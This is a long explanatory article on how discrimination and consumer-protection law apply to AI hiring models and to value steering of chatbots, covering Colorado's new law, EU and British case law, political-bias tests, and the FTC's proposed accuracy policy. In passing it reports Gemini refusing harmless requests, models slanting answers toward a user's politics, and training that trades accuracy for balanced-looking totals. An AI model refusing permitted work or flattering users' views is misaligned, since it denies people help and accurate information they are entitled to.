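Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) says that developers and deployers may be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws for decisions that an automated system materially influenced. Courts must divide the fault between them, and a developer is responsible only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. Companies also can't use a contract to shift liability for their own discrimination.

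Developers may be more exposed to lawsuits than they would have been under SB 24-205, because only the attorney general could have brought a case under that law, while rejected applicants can sue under the older laws. Derek Mobley had to persuade a federal judge that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, whereas an applicant in Colorado can point to the new law, which mentions developers. But the new law also says that it creates no new right to sue, so a developer could still argue that the older laws never applied to it.

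xAI might be able to keep Grok outside the new law altogether. The law doesn't cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions about people and its terms of use forbid them. But xAI's complaint lists screening résumés among the things that people can do with Grok.

The next step in the lawsuit depends on Weiser's rules for the new law. He must adopt them by January 1, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and they were still a draft at a public hearing on October 26. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year before the rules apply (Crenshaw, 2026, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), while EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organizations asked for stronger rules. xAI must request its injunction within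 28 days of the final rules, which would be by January 29 if Weiser adopts them on January 1. Under the April order, he can't start enforcing the new law until after the court has ruled.

By then, most of what the equal protection claims attacked will be gone. The diversity exemption and the duty that supposedly compelled companies to balance their results no longer exist. xAI can still object to the disclosure rules on free speech grounds. But to revive the compelled discrimination claim, the Justice Department would have to challenge the provision on liability under Colorado's existing civil rights laws, which also apply to employers that don't use AI.

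## Do European and British law draw the line elsewhere?

European and British law also distinguish unequal treatment from neutral rules with unequal effects, but an employer's intentions matter less. Both have separate rules on when an employer may favor an under-represented group.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU equality law consists mainly of directives, which member countries must write into their own law. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favorably than another in a comparable situation "on grounds of" a protected characteristic. An employer can't justify it, apart from a few exceptions listed in the law. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a rule if it pursues a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary for that aim.

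*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between direct and indirect discrimination with two cases about sex. Rejecting police applicants shorter than 1.70 meters is indirect discrimination, even though the rule excludes most women. Rejecting someone for being pregnant is direct discrimination, because pregnancy is "inseparably linked" to sex. The paper also notes that direct discrimination doesn't require intent, so it covers more cases than disparate treatment does in the United States.

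Britain's *Equality Act 2010* has the same structure. Section 13 covers direct discrimination, which employers usually can't justify, and section 19 covers indirect discrimination, which they can justify as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Good intentions don't excuse direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people over the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim for free, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council only wanted to help retired people, but the country's highest court held that it had directly discriminated against him because of his sex. Mishcon de Reya's *Has analysis of AI systems potentially discriminatory impact been too narrow* treats the case as the classic example of an inherently discriminatory proxy.

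Separate cutoffs are direct discrimination in both systems, because the woman from A who scored 0.64 would have got the job with the same score in B. If the employer keeps its first model, applicants from B can claim indirect discrimination. They don't need statistics, and once they raise a reasonable suspicion, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. Europe has no four-fifths rule that defines how small a gap must be. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, argues that automated fairness checks need fixed thresholds of this kind, whereas European courts interpret discrimination law differently from case to case.

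### Favoring one of two comparable candidates

An employer that uses separate cutoffs would have to rely on the law of positive action, which allows some measures that favor a disadvantaged group. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set the limits on such measures in a series of cases about women in public-sector jobs.

In *Kalanke v Bremen* (1995), a German city's law gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half the posts at a pay level. A conciliation board found two applicants, Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glißmann, equally qualified to manage a section of the parks department, so the law required the city to prefer Glißmann. The court held that the law could not give women such "absolute and unconditional priority". It also objected that the city was aiming for equal representation at every level, which should result only from equal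 opportunities. A demographic parity target is open to the same objection.

Two years later, in *Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the court accepted a similar rule with an added clause. Women had priority "unless reasons specific to an individual [male] candidate tilt the balance in his favour." The court reasoned that equally qualified men and women don't necessarily have equal chances, because employers often assume that a woman will interrupt her career or work less flexible hours. But it required the authority to assess every candidate objectively and drop the priority when a man's individual circumstances outweighed it. The French and British governments objected that this clause would matter only in exceptional cases, so the usual result would be the same as in Bremen. That may be true, but the clause still entitles each man to have his own case considered, which a lower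 cutoff for women does not.

*Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000) concerned 30 professorships that Sweden had created to bring more women into senior academic posts. Universities filling them had to choose a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man unless the difference was very large. The University of Göteborg appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist to a chair in hydrospheric science over Leif Anderson, although most of the selection board thought he was considerably better qualified. The court ruled against the scheme because it ultimately selected people for their sex even when their merits were inferior. Limiting the scheme to a fixed number of posts didn't make it lawful. However, the court said an employer may prefer a woman whose merits are "equivalent or substantially equivalent" to a man's, if it assesses all the candidates individually.

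The American agency that promoted Diane Joyce, who scored 73 in her interview, over a man who scored 75 might well have passed this test too. Separate cutoffs in the hiring example would fail it, because they automatically put a man in B who scored 0.58 ahead of a woman in A who scored 0.64, without anyone considering either of them individually.

### Ties in a ranking model

Britain's version of the tie-break is in section 159 of the *Equality Act 2010*. An employer may prefer a candidate from a group that it reasonably thinks is disadvantaged or under-represented, but only if that candidate is "as qualified as" the other, the preference is proportionate, and the employer has no policy of favoring the group. The government's explanatory notes to the Act say that employers judge qualifications by their own criteria for the job, such as competence and professional performance. According to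 the notes, hiring a less qualified woman because women are under-represented is unlawful direct discrimination.

A model that gives everyone a precise score produces few exact ties, so an employer might treat close scores as equal. Suppose the 36 people from A who scored between 0.62 and 0.66 are spread evenly over that range, and the 36 people from B who scored between 0.56 and 0.62 are spread evenly over theirs. The table shows the most B could gain if the employer settled every tie in B's favor.

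| Scores treated as equal | Places that move to B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 to 0.63 | 6 | 0.57 |
| 0.59 to 0.65 | 18 | 0.72 |
| 0.56 to 0.66 | 36 | 1.00 |

To reach parity, the employer would have to claim that 0.56 and 0.66 are the same score. Even the narrowest band would be unlawful if ties automatically went to B, because that would be a policy of favoring the group.

The employer's best argument is that the scores are imprecise. If applicants' scores typically moved by 0.05 when they played the games again, the difference between 0.58 and 0.64 might mean very little. But the employer relies on equally small differences when it ranks everyone else. A British police force took a similar approach in *Furlong v Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019), treating all 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equally qualified and then giving preference to those from under-represented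 groups. An employment tribunal didn't accept that they were all equal and ruled for Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force had turned down. The decision doesn't bind other tribunals, but it clearly shows the legal risk of treating a wide band of candidates as equal.

An employer would do better to have people compare the closely matched candidates. The model's only input is how applicants played 12 games, so it can't take account of their "specific personal situations", which the European Court of Justice requires.

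The EU court has allowed more at the interview stage. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted guaranteed interviews for qualified women in fields where they were under-represented, because an interview gives someone an opportunity without deciding who gets the job. EU law may therefore be somewhat more permissive toward a model that only chooses whom to interview.

### When only the training uses group data

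Whether reweighting or a parity penalty counts as direct discrimination could decide the case. If so, the employer has no general justification defense, and it can't use the tie-break because it didn't compare candidates individually. Otherwise, the woman from A would have to show indirect discrimination, which is hard when the model selects 24 percent of each group.

Courts have given little guidance on this. UK Labour Law Blog (2020) found no British case that directly addressed discrimination by algorithms at work. The closest European comparison is *Test-Achats* (2011), an insurance case. An EU directive prohibited insurers from charging men and women different prices, but let countries make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The European Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from December 21, 2012, because it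 had no time limit and worked against the directive's purpose.

The outcome resembles *Manhart*, the American case about pension contributions, but the EU rule is narrower in one respect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) state that workplace pension schemes may still pay men and women different benefits when actuarial data justify it.

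The guidelines also let insurers keep using data about sex for overall calculations, such as setting reserves, as long as no individual's price differs because of it. Insurers may use factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". By analogy, an employer could use group data while building a model. It could keep work experience as a feature even if men have more of it, but not hair length, which predicts sex but not performance. The analogy is weaker for a parity penalty, because the penalty is meant to change which individuals get jobs, while an insurer can set reserves without changing anyone's price.

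*Badeck* offers better support for some corrections. As the court recalled in *Abrahamsson*, employers may, under *Badeck*, choose neutral criteria that generally favor women, such as not counting part-time work or childcare breaks against a candidate. The court approved of the aim, which it called "substantive, rather than formal, equality". An employer in Hamburg that stops its model from penalizing career breaks therefore has a strong case, even if it openly does so to help women. The US Attorney General's guidance, by contrast, warns against choosing neutral criteria for that kind of reason.

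But the court also required such criteria to be transparent and open to review. An employer can explain why it removed career breaks from a model. Explaining a penalty that changed thousands of the model's internal numbers would be much harder, and defending a model that had learned to reward long hair would be harder still.

Most European scholars have treated biased models as a problem of indirect discrimination. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues that some common kinds of bias are legally direct discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to models that rely on inherently discriminatory proxies. An employer generally couldn't justify using such a model.

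These scholars are mainly concerned with biased models, but direct discrimination law protects members of every group, so their argument could also apply to a corrected model. If the model's proxies reveal group membership completely, a court could reasonably treat it like the pension-age rule in *James*. Most models in use rely on much weaker proxies, closer to height in the rule for police applicants. Nobody has established how accurately a combination of weak proxies must reveal a person's group before using it becomes direct discrimination.

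Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, would instead ask whether the decision-maker regarded a person's protected characteristic as a reason for treating them adversely. An employer that reweights its data to correct managers' unfair ratings has a good answer, because it acted on the belief that the ratings were wrong. If the employer used a parity penalty, the woman from A could say that it set out to lower her group's scores. The employer could reply that it never counted her own membership of A as a reason to reject her, but this reply is less convincing when the number of jobs is fixed.

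The burden of proof may also help her. Once she has evidence that suggests direct discrimination, the employer must show that her group was not the reason for her rejection. Mishcon de Reya warns that this will be very difficult for an employer that doesn't clearly understand how its algorithm works.

British employers have more freedom before they start selecting people. Section 158 of the *Equality Act 2010* allows proportionate measures such as extra training for a disadvantaged group, and could plausibly cover an effort to collect better training examples from B. But it doesn't apply to the hiring preferences that section 159 covers. If a court decided that a corrected model favored people from B because of their group, the employer would have to meet the tie-break rule.

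### Permission to use sensitive data

To find or correct a racial gap, a developer usually needs to know people's race. EU data protection law generally prohibits using data about race, religion, health and some other sensitive matters, though sex is not on the list. In 2018, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued for combining data protection law with discrimination law, partly because victims can't prove their case without access to the data and the model.

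Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made an exception to the prohibition for developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring tools. They could use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, replaced this provision with a broader Article 4a, which also covers businesses that use high-risk systems and developers and users of other AI systems and models. An employer can now rely on the exception to test a vendor's model for bias, although Article 4a doesn't require such testing.

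The EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January to keep the "strictly necessary" standard, the National Law Review reports, and the final text keeps it. The same reform postponed the main duties for high-risk hiring systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Article 4a requires that the employer be unable to correct the bias with other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records. The employer must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions fit training-only use much better than they fit separate cutoffs. Separate cutoffs would require the race of every new applicant for as long as the employer used the model, and they would never improve the scores themselves.

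Permission to use the data also doesn't make a preference lawful. Article 4a creates an exception to data protection law, but not to the equality directives. Its stated purposes include correcting bias that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and separate cutoffs are discrimination of that kind. Article 4a was written for work such as using racial data to discover that one game underrates people in B, removing the game for everyone and deleting the data. If the employer instead uses the data to set a lower cutoff for B, the woman who scored 0.64 can sue for direct discrimination, even if the employer has met every data protection condition.

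Article 4a also doesn't define bias as a difference in selection rates. In the version of the hiring example where half of A and a quarter of B could do the job well, the first model selects capable people from both groups at the same rate. The employer would therefore have trouble showing that it strictly needed racial data to correct a bias in that model, let alone to bring the impact ratio to 1.

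British law makes a similar distinction, although Britain has not adopted the AI Act. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organizations use some sensitive data to monitor equality of opportunity, but that permission doesn't cover decisions about a particular person.

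## Does the same conflict arise when a chatbot's values are trained?

Most chatbot requests, such as explaining a tax proposal, writing an essay or drawing a picture, don't involve a decision about a person, like whether to hire them. Developers still have to choose how the chatbot handles these requests. Value steering means training or instructing a model to express chosen values, priorities or a chosen balance of views in its answers.

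A developer can train a chatbot toward an overall result, such as agreeing equally often with the left and the right, or toward a standard that every answer has to meet. These goals can conflict, much as equal selection rates can conflict with fair treatment of each applicant. But discrimination law seldom settles this conflict, because a slanted essay about taxes doesn't usually involve treating any particular person worse.

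### How developers steer values

Developers can steer a chatbot's values with the same preference training they use to reduce bias in résumé screening. If raters prefer answers that fit their own politics, the model can develop a political slant even when the developer never mentions politics.

A written constitution makes the developer's choices explicit. Anthropic published the current constitution for its chatbot, Claude, in January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to create training examples and rank answers.

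Askell and Carlsmith mostly explain their reasons in *Claude's Constitution* instead of giving bare rules. They accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but argue that rules work badly in situations nobody anticipated. They also think that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behavior broadly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this doesn't help, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. They keep absolute rules for a few extreme dangers, such as helping to make biological weapons.

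In character training, the developer rewards answers that more closely match a list of traits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives several examples of these traits, including avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people disagree.

Developers can also steer a model without training it by using a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic found that its system prompt can make a substantial difference, though Claude sometimes departs from it. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left on contentious topics. Prompting could move many of the models toward a more neutral stance that more users trusted.

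### A balanced total with worse answers

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 100 yes-or-no questions about disputed facts, such as whether a particular policy reduced crime. On each question, one answer helps the left's case and the other helps the right's. The evidence supports the left's answer on 60 questions and the right's on 40, though the example would also work with the numbers reversed.

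A model that follows the evidence gives the left's answer 60 times. If the developer trains it toward a 50:50 balance, it has to get at least ten questions wrong. It may get many more wrong, because the target doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

| Model | Left's answer, on the 60 questions where it is correct | Left's answer, on the 40 where it is wrong | Balance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
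| Follows the evidence | 60 | 0 | 60:40 | 100 |
| Most accurate at 50:50 | 50 | 0 | 50:50 | 90 |
| Coin flip, on average | 30 | 20 | 50:50 | 50 |

If the model gives the left's answer on *a* of the first 60 questions, it must give it on 50 − *a* of the other 40 to reach the target. The number of correct answers is then

$$a+\bigl(40-(50-a)\bigr)=2a-10$$

Since *a* can be anything from 10 to 50, a perfectly balanced model could get as few as 10 questions right or as many as 90.

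The developer could instead require the same standard of evidence for every question and accept a 60:40 total. An uneven total would still be worth investigating, because the standard might favor one side. Regulators have likewise treated a low impact ratio as a warning sign. For example, if the developer counts only academic studies as evidence, the model may provide little information on questions that academics have neglected. This resembles a neutral hiring requirement that excludes more of one group.

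### Consistent help with an uneven total

Many political requests have no correct answer. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to help them write a letter about a local rent control measure, and 70 support the measure while 30 oppose it. If the chatbot helps everyone equally well, it produces 70 letters for the measure and 30 against it.

To equalize the totals at 30 each, the developer would have to turn away 40 supporters. Each of them could complain that an opponent who made the same kind of request got help. This is close to the complaint of the woman from A who scored 0.64 in the hiring example. But the employer had only 240 jobs, while a chatbot can write a good letter for everyone. If it writes worse letters for one side, the developer can usually improve them without making the other side's letters worse.

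Some of Anthropic's instructions combine the two approaches. Under one trait, Claude should answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". For a single answer, this works as a rule about tone and fairness. But across the 100 factual questions, a reader might guess the model's politics from 60 correct answers that happen to help the left. Training could remove that impression only by making some answers less accurate or less clear.

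Askell and Carlsmith likewise hope that people of every political persuasion will "rightly" trust Claude to be fair. The qualifier matters because a developer could win every group's approval by training a model to flatter each one. Their more specific instructions are mostly about individual answers. By default, Claude should be accurate, use neutral terms, and give the best case for most viewpoints when asked.

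### Google's image generator

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got some pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also drew some of the American founders as people of color. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people and began restoring the feature that August with a newer model.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

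Image models can easily repeat stereotypes in their training data, for instance by drawing nearly every doctor as a white man, and Google was trying to prevent this. If someone asks for a person walking a dog, no particular race or sex is correct, so varying them across pictures makes no picture worse. A request for German soldiers in 1943 leaves much less room for variation. Google could have avoided the worst failures with a rule that each image must follow the request and its historical setting, and vary only what they leave unspecified. The mix across all images would then depend partly on what people asked for.

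### Matching what a population thinks

Developers could also take their target from public opinion. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is:

$$P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{population}}(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is a question and *y* is a possible answer. If 70 percent of the population would say yes, the model outputs yes 70 percent of the time. Such a model is useful for trying out a survey before asking real people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists two widely used tests of how well models match a population's answers, OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA.

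Matching the spread of opinion in a population is a poor goal for a chatbot that gives advice. If 20 percent of people believe a false claim about vaccines, a model that matches the population perfectly will repeat the claim to one user in five. Sorensen and colleagues recognize that such a model would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. They also ask which population a general chatbot like ChatGPT should match. Researchers haven't settled this, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the choice between a whole population, a country and a smaller group as one of two basic questions for the field.

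Ordinary preference training doesn't match a population either, because it tends to turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer *a* and 40 percent prefer *b*. A reward model fitted to their choices gives *a* a reward about 0.41 higher. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from where it started, and a number β sets how strict the limit is. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first, the best it can do under this limit is

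$$P(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)/\beta}}$$

When β is 0.1, the model gives the majority's answer 98 percent of the time. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that standard training makes models reflect the spread of human opinion less well.

As an alternative for advice, Sorensen and colleagues propose a model that presents every reasonable view in one answer, which they call Overton pluralism. Everyone who asks gets the same range of views. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and they warn that a bad choice could create false balance. They suggest stating how much support each view has. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives directly, whereas an earlier method combined the outputs of several models.

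### Tests of political balance

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
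- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully without being asked to
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts affected objectivity more than charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

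OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers all topics, including recipes and computer code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 percent of US conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share is similar for ChatGPT, as many as 0.17 percent of its responses on those topics could show bias, which is still low.

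In November 2025 Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. Each pair contained the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as requests for essays supporting a Democratic and a Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
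| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treated the top four as about equal. It also measured how often models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Refusal rates ranged from nearly zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 percent of answers.

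Both companies' tests avoid the main weakness of a 50:50 target, because opposite errors don't cancel. If a model favors the left on one pair and the right on another, that counts as two failures in Anthropic's test. But the test can still reward false balance. Some prompts are requests for research that supports a position, and the grader checks for similarly strong evidence on both sides, so an accurate model could lose points when the research is one-sided.

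The choice of grader also affects the results somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of individual even-handedness judgments, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most on Llama 4.

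Scores have since risen. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, reports 98.3 percent even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and a drop in refusals from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slight improvement over Opus 5. An October post by Anthropic gives 99 percent for its three Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that could not find the number of prompt pairs or the grader. With scores this high, the test can't show much more improvement. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) cites the company's 2025 test and gives no new scores.

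### What the tests can miss

Anthropic's 2025 test grades one answer to one short prompt, but a chatbot with memory can adapt to what it has learned about a user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers just before the November midterms. The researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

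The effect is small, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But the shifts go in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans. If equal numbers of each asked, the average could look balanced even though both groups got answers slanted toward what they already believed.

Researchers can also compare a model with political parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on a study of more than 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. Most of the models usually landed near the middle of the parties' positions, while Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. This is useful to Swedish voters, but the middle depends on where the parties stand. If several parties changed their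 positions on migration, a model could end up further from the middle even if its answers stayed the same.

It is even harder to check whether a model reached its answer for the reasons its developer taught it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed organizations' decision policies. In one field, the models' final answers were about equally accurate, even though some models followed the intended process much more closely than others. So a developer that trains on reasons, as Anthropic tries to, can't confirm that the training worked just by counting good answers.

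### Who is treated worse?

Good results across all users don't excuse a bad answer to one of them, just as promoting Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones didn't excuse Connecticut from justifying its exam in *Teal*. But discrimination law generally applies only when a person loses out in a setting it covers, such as work, credit or housing. Gemini's pictures of German soldiers were inaccurate and offended many people, but no one lost out on a job or a loan because of them.

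The 40 rent control supporters whom the chatbot turned away are easier to identify, but the main federal discrimination laws on jobs, credit and housing don't cover political opinion. British law might help them more, because the Equality Act covers services to the public and protects philosophical beliefs, which can include some political philosophies. Whether a slanted chatbot deceives its customers is a separate legal question.

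Some ordinary chatbot uses come closer to what American discrimination law covers. If a company deliberately gave Black subscribers worse answers than white ones, the Black subscribers could plausibly sue under section 1981, since a subscription is a contract. The pictures in housing advertisements can also lead to a claim. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), a federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed over real estate advertisements in which nearly all the human models were white. A landlord who uses an image generator to make advertisements could face a similar claim.

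The conflict is clearest when an employer uses a general chatbot to screen applicants. Suppose a developer trains a model to make half the engineers in its stories women. No reader is treated worse by a story about a female engineer. But if the same training also leads the model to favor women's résumés, a man who would have passed under a woman's name has lost an opportunity because of his sex. This possibility is worth testing given Askell and Carlsmith's view that narrow training often has broad effects, although hiring audits have not isolated the cause of the preferences they found. If nobody meant to affect hiring, the man might struggle to prove intent in the United States, while direct discrimination in Europe doesn't require it.

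In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 reads a short story and answers a question about one of the people in it, such as which of two people was forgetful. If the correct answer would confirm a stereotype, the model was slightly more likely to say it couldn't tell, even when the story made the answer clear. Its bias score was −0.91 percent, where zero means no lean in either direction. In conversation, this tendency produces an occasional unhelpful reply. It could matter more in hiring, where a model asked whether applicants met a requirement might judge two people differently on the same evidence.

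An employer can't rely on a chatbot's political score to rule this out. Businesses that build tools on Claude don't have to follow the even-handedness standards Anthropic sets for its consumer app, and they can configure the model to reflect their own values within Anthropic's usage policy. The employer would need to test its own version, with its own prompt, by changing only the names on real résumés and by comparing selection rates among actual applicants.

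## May the federal government police or dictate how a model is steered?

Discrimination law seldom applies to a chatbot's essay about taxes, but federal officials have found other ways to act against steering they dislike. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed treating undisclosed steering as deception. The White House has set conditions on the language models that agencies buy. A government could also order developers to change what their models produce, as xAI says Colorado did. The First Amendment restricts all three approaches, but it leaves the government the most freedom when it is buying models.

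### Undisclosed steering as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, the FTC released a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The FTC's two commissioners both voted to ask for comments because, the agency said, companies may be manipulating their systems "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy" (FTC, 2026).

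In the FTC's view, AI companies have told consumers "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. A company that secretly trains a model toward something else may therefore be deceiving its customers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's example of a company that distorts factual answers "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts." According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the FTC worries that people will pay for a service that doesn't work as advertised, or will rely on worse answers because of a developer's "hidden agenda."

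The FTC has used the same three-part test for deception since 1983. A claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumer must be acting reasonably, and the matter must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The company's motive is irrelevant. The FTC also doesn't have to prove that the company deceived a particular customer, as Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, acknowledges.

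Suppose a vendor trains the hiring model with a parity penalty and sells it to the employer. In the last row of the table, the vendor used no penalty, but its model makes mistakes.

| What the vendor tells the employer | Likely to mislead a reasonable buyer? | Material? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks people only by predicted performance | Yes | Presumed | Yes |
| Nothing about the penalty | Only if buyers expect that there isn't one | Probably, but the FTC may need evidence | Disputed |
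| A prominent notice about the penalty | No | Yes | No |
| Nothing about errors, and the model misjudges some applicants | Only if the vendor overstated its reliability | Yes | Not by itself |

Hardly anyone disputes that a false description of a product is deceptive. Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, agrees in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that buyers deserve to know when a developer has designed a system for materially different goals from the ones they expect. He also cites several cases in which the FTC has already acted against false claims about AI, including one against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence. So a company can also break this law by claiming that a biased model is fair.

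The dispute is mostly about what companies don't say about how they steer their models. The FTC relies partly on slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, such as "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion". Sayyed regards much of this as puffery, the kind of vague boast that the FTC itself says consumers don't take seriously. He argues that if the FTC believes people hear a specific promise in these slogans, it needs evidence for each company, such as surveys. The FTC does cite a figure that users accept more than 90 percent of AI answers without checking them, but this shows that people rely on the answers, not what they assume about training.

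The FTC also concedes that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. It admits in a footnote that the exact line for bias "may be difficult to draw". ICLE, a law and economics research center, examined what the major providers tell their customers and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for enforcement.

The FTC has a stronger case against a specialized product than against a general chatbot. An employer that buys software to predict job performance can reasonably expect that the vendor hasn't also trained it toward a hidden target. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a marriage has much vaguer expectations.

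### Disclosure and its costs

A vendor can avoid liability by telling customers about the penalty, but the FTC would not accept a disclosure that is buried in the terms of service or contradicted by later marketing. Arnold & Porter finds it unclear whether a developer could simply state that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law.

Section 5 protects people from being misled about a product, so a vendor can comply with it and still sell a model that is unlawful to use. If the vendor tells the employer that it trained the model toward equal selection rates, it hasn't misled the employer about that. But the woman from A who scored 0.64 can still sue for disparate treatment, and she can now use the vendor's disclosure as evidence of what the model was trained to do.

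The FTC says that hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model produces because of technical limits, don't violate Section 5 by themselves. A company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with about 20 other attorneys general, warns against making this exception too broad. As technology improves, a developer may be able to prevent more of these errors and choose not to.

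### Which undisclosed goals count?

The FTC's examples of improper goals include "equity", correcting historical injustices and avoiding disparate impact. It exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, and limits that developers impose for cybersecurity. Sayyed objects that a customer whose request runs into an undisclosed safety rule also doesn't get what she asked for. He would let the FTC treat the two kinds of steering differently only if it had evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. That evidence might not be hard to find for the most dangerous requests, since few people would be surprised that a chatbot won't help them build a weapon.

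Political balance is a harder case for the FTC. In the example of 100 disputed factual questions, the evidence favors one side on 60 and the other on 40. A chatbot trained to split its answers 50:50 will get at least ten wrong. The result looks neutral, but a developer that doesn't disclose this training is steering the chatbot away from accuracy without telling users. If the FTC applied its theory consistently, it would have to object to this too.

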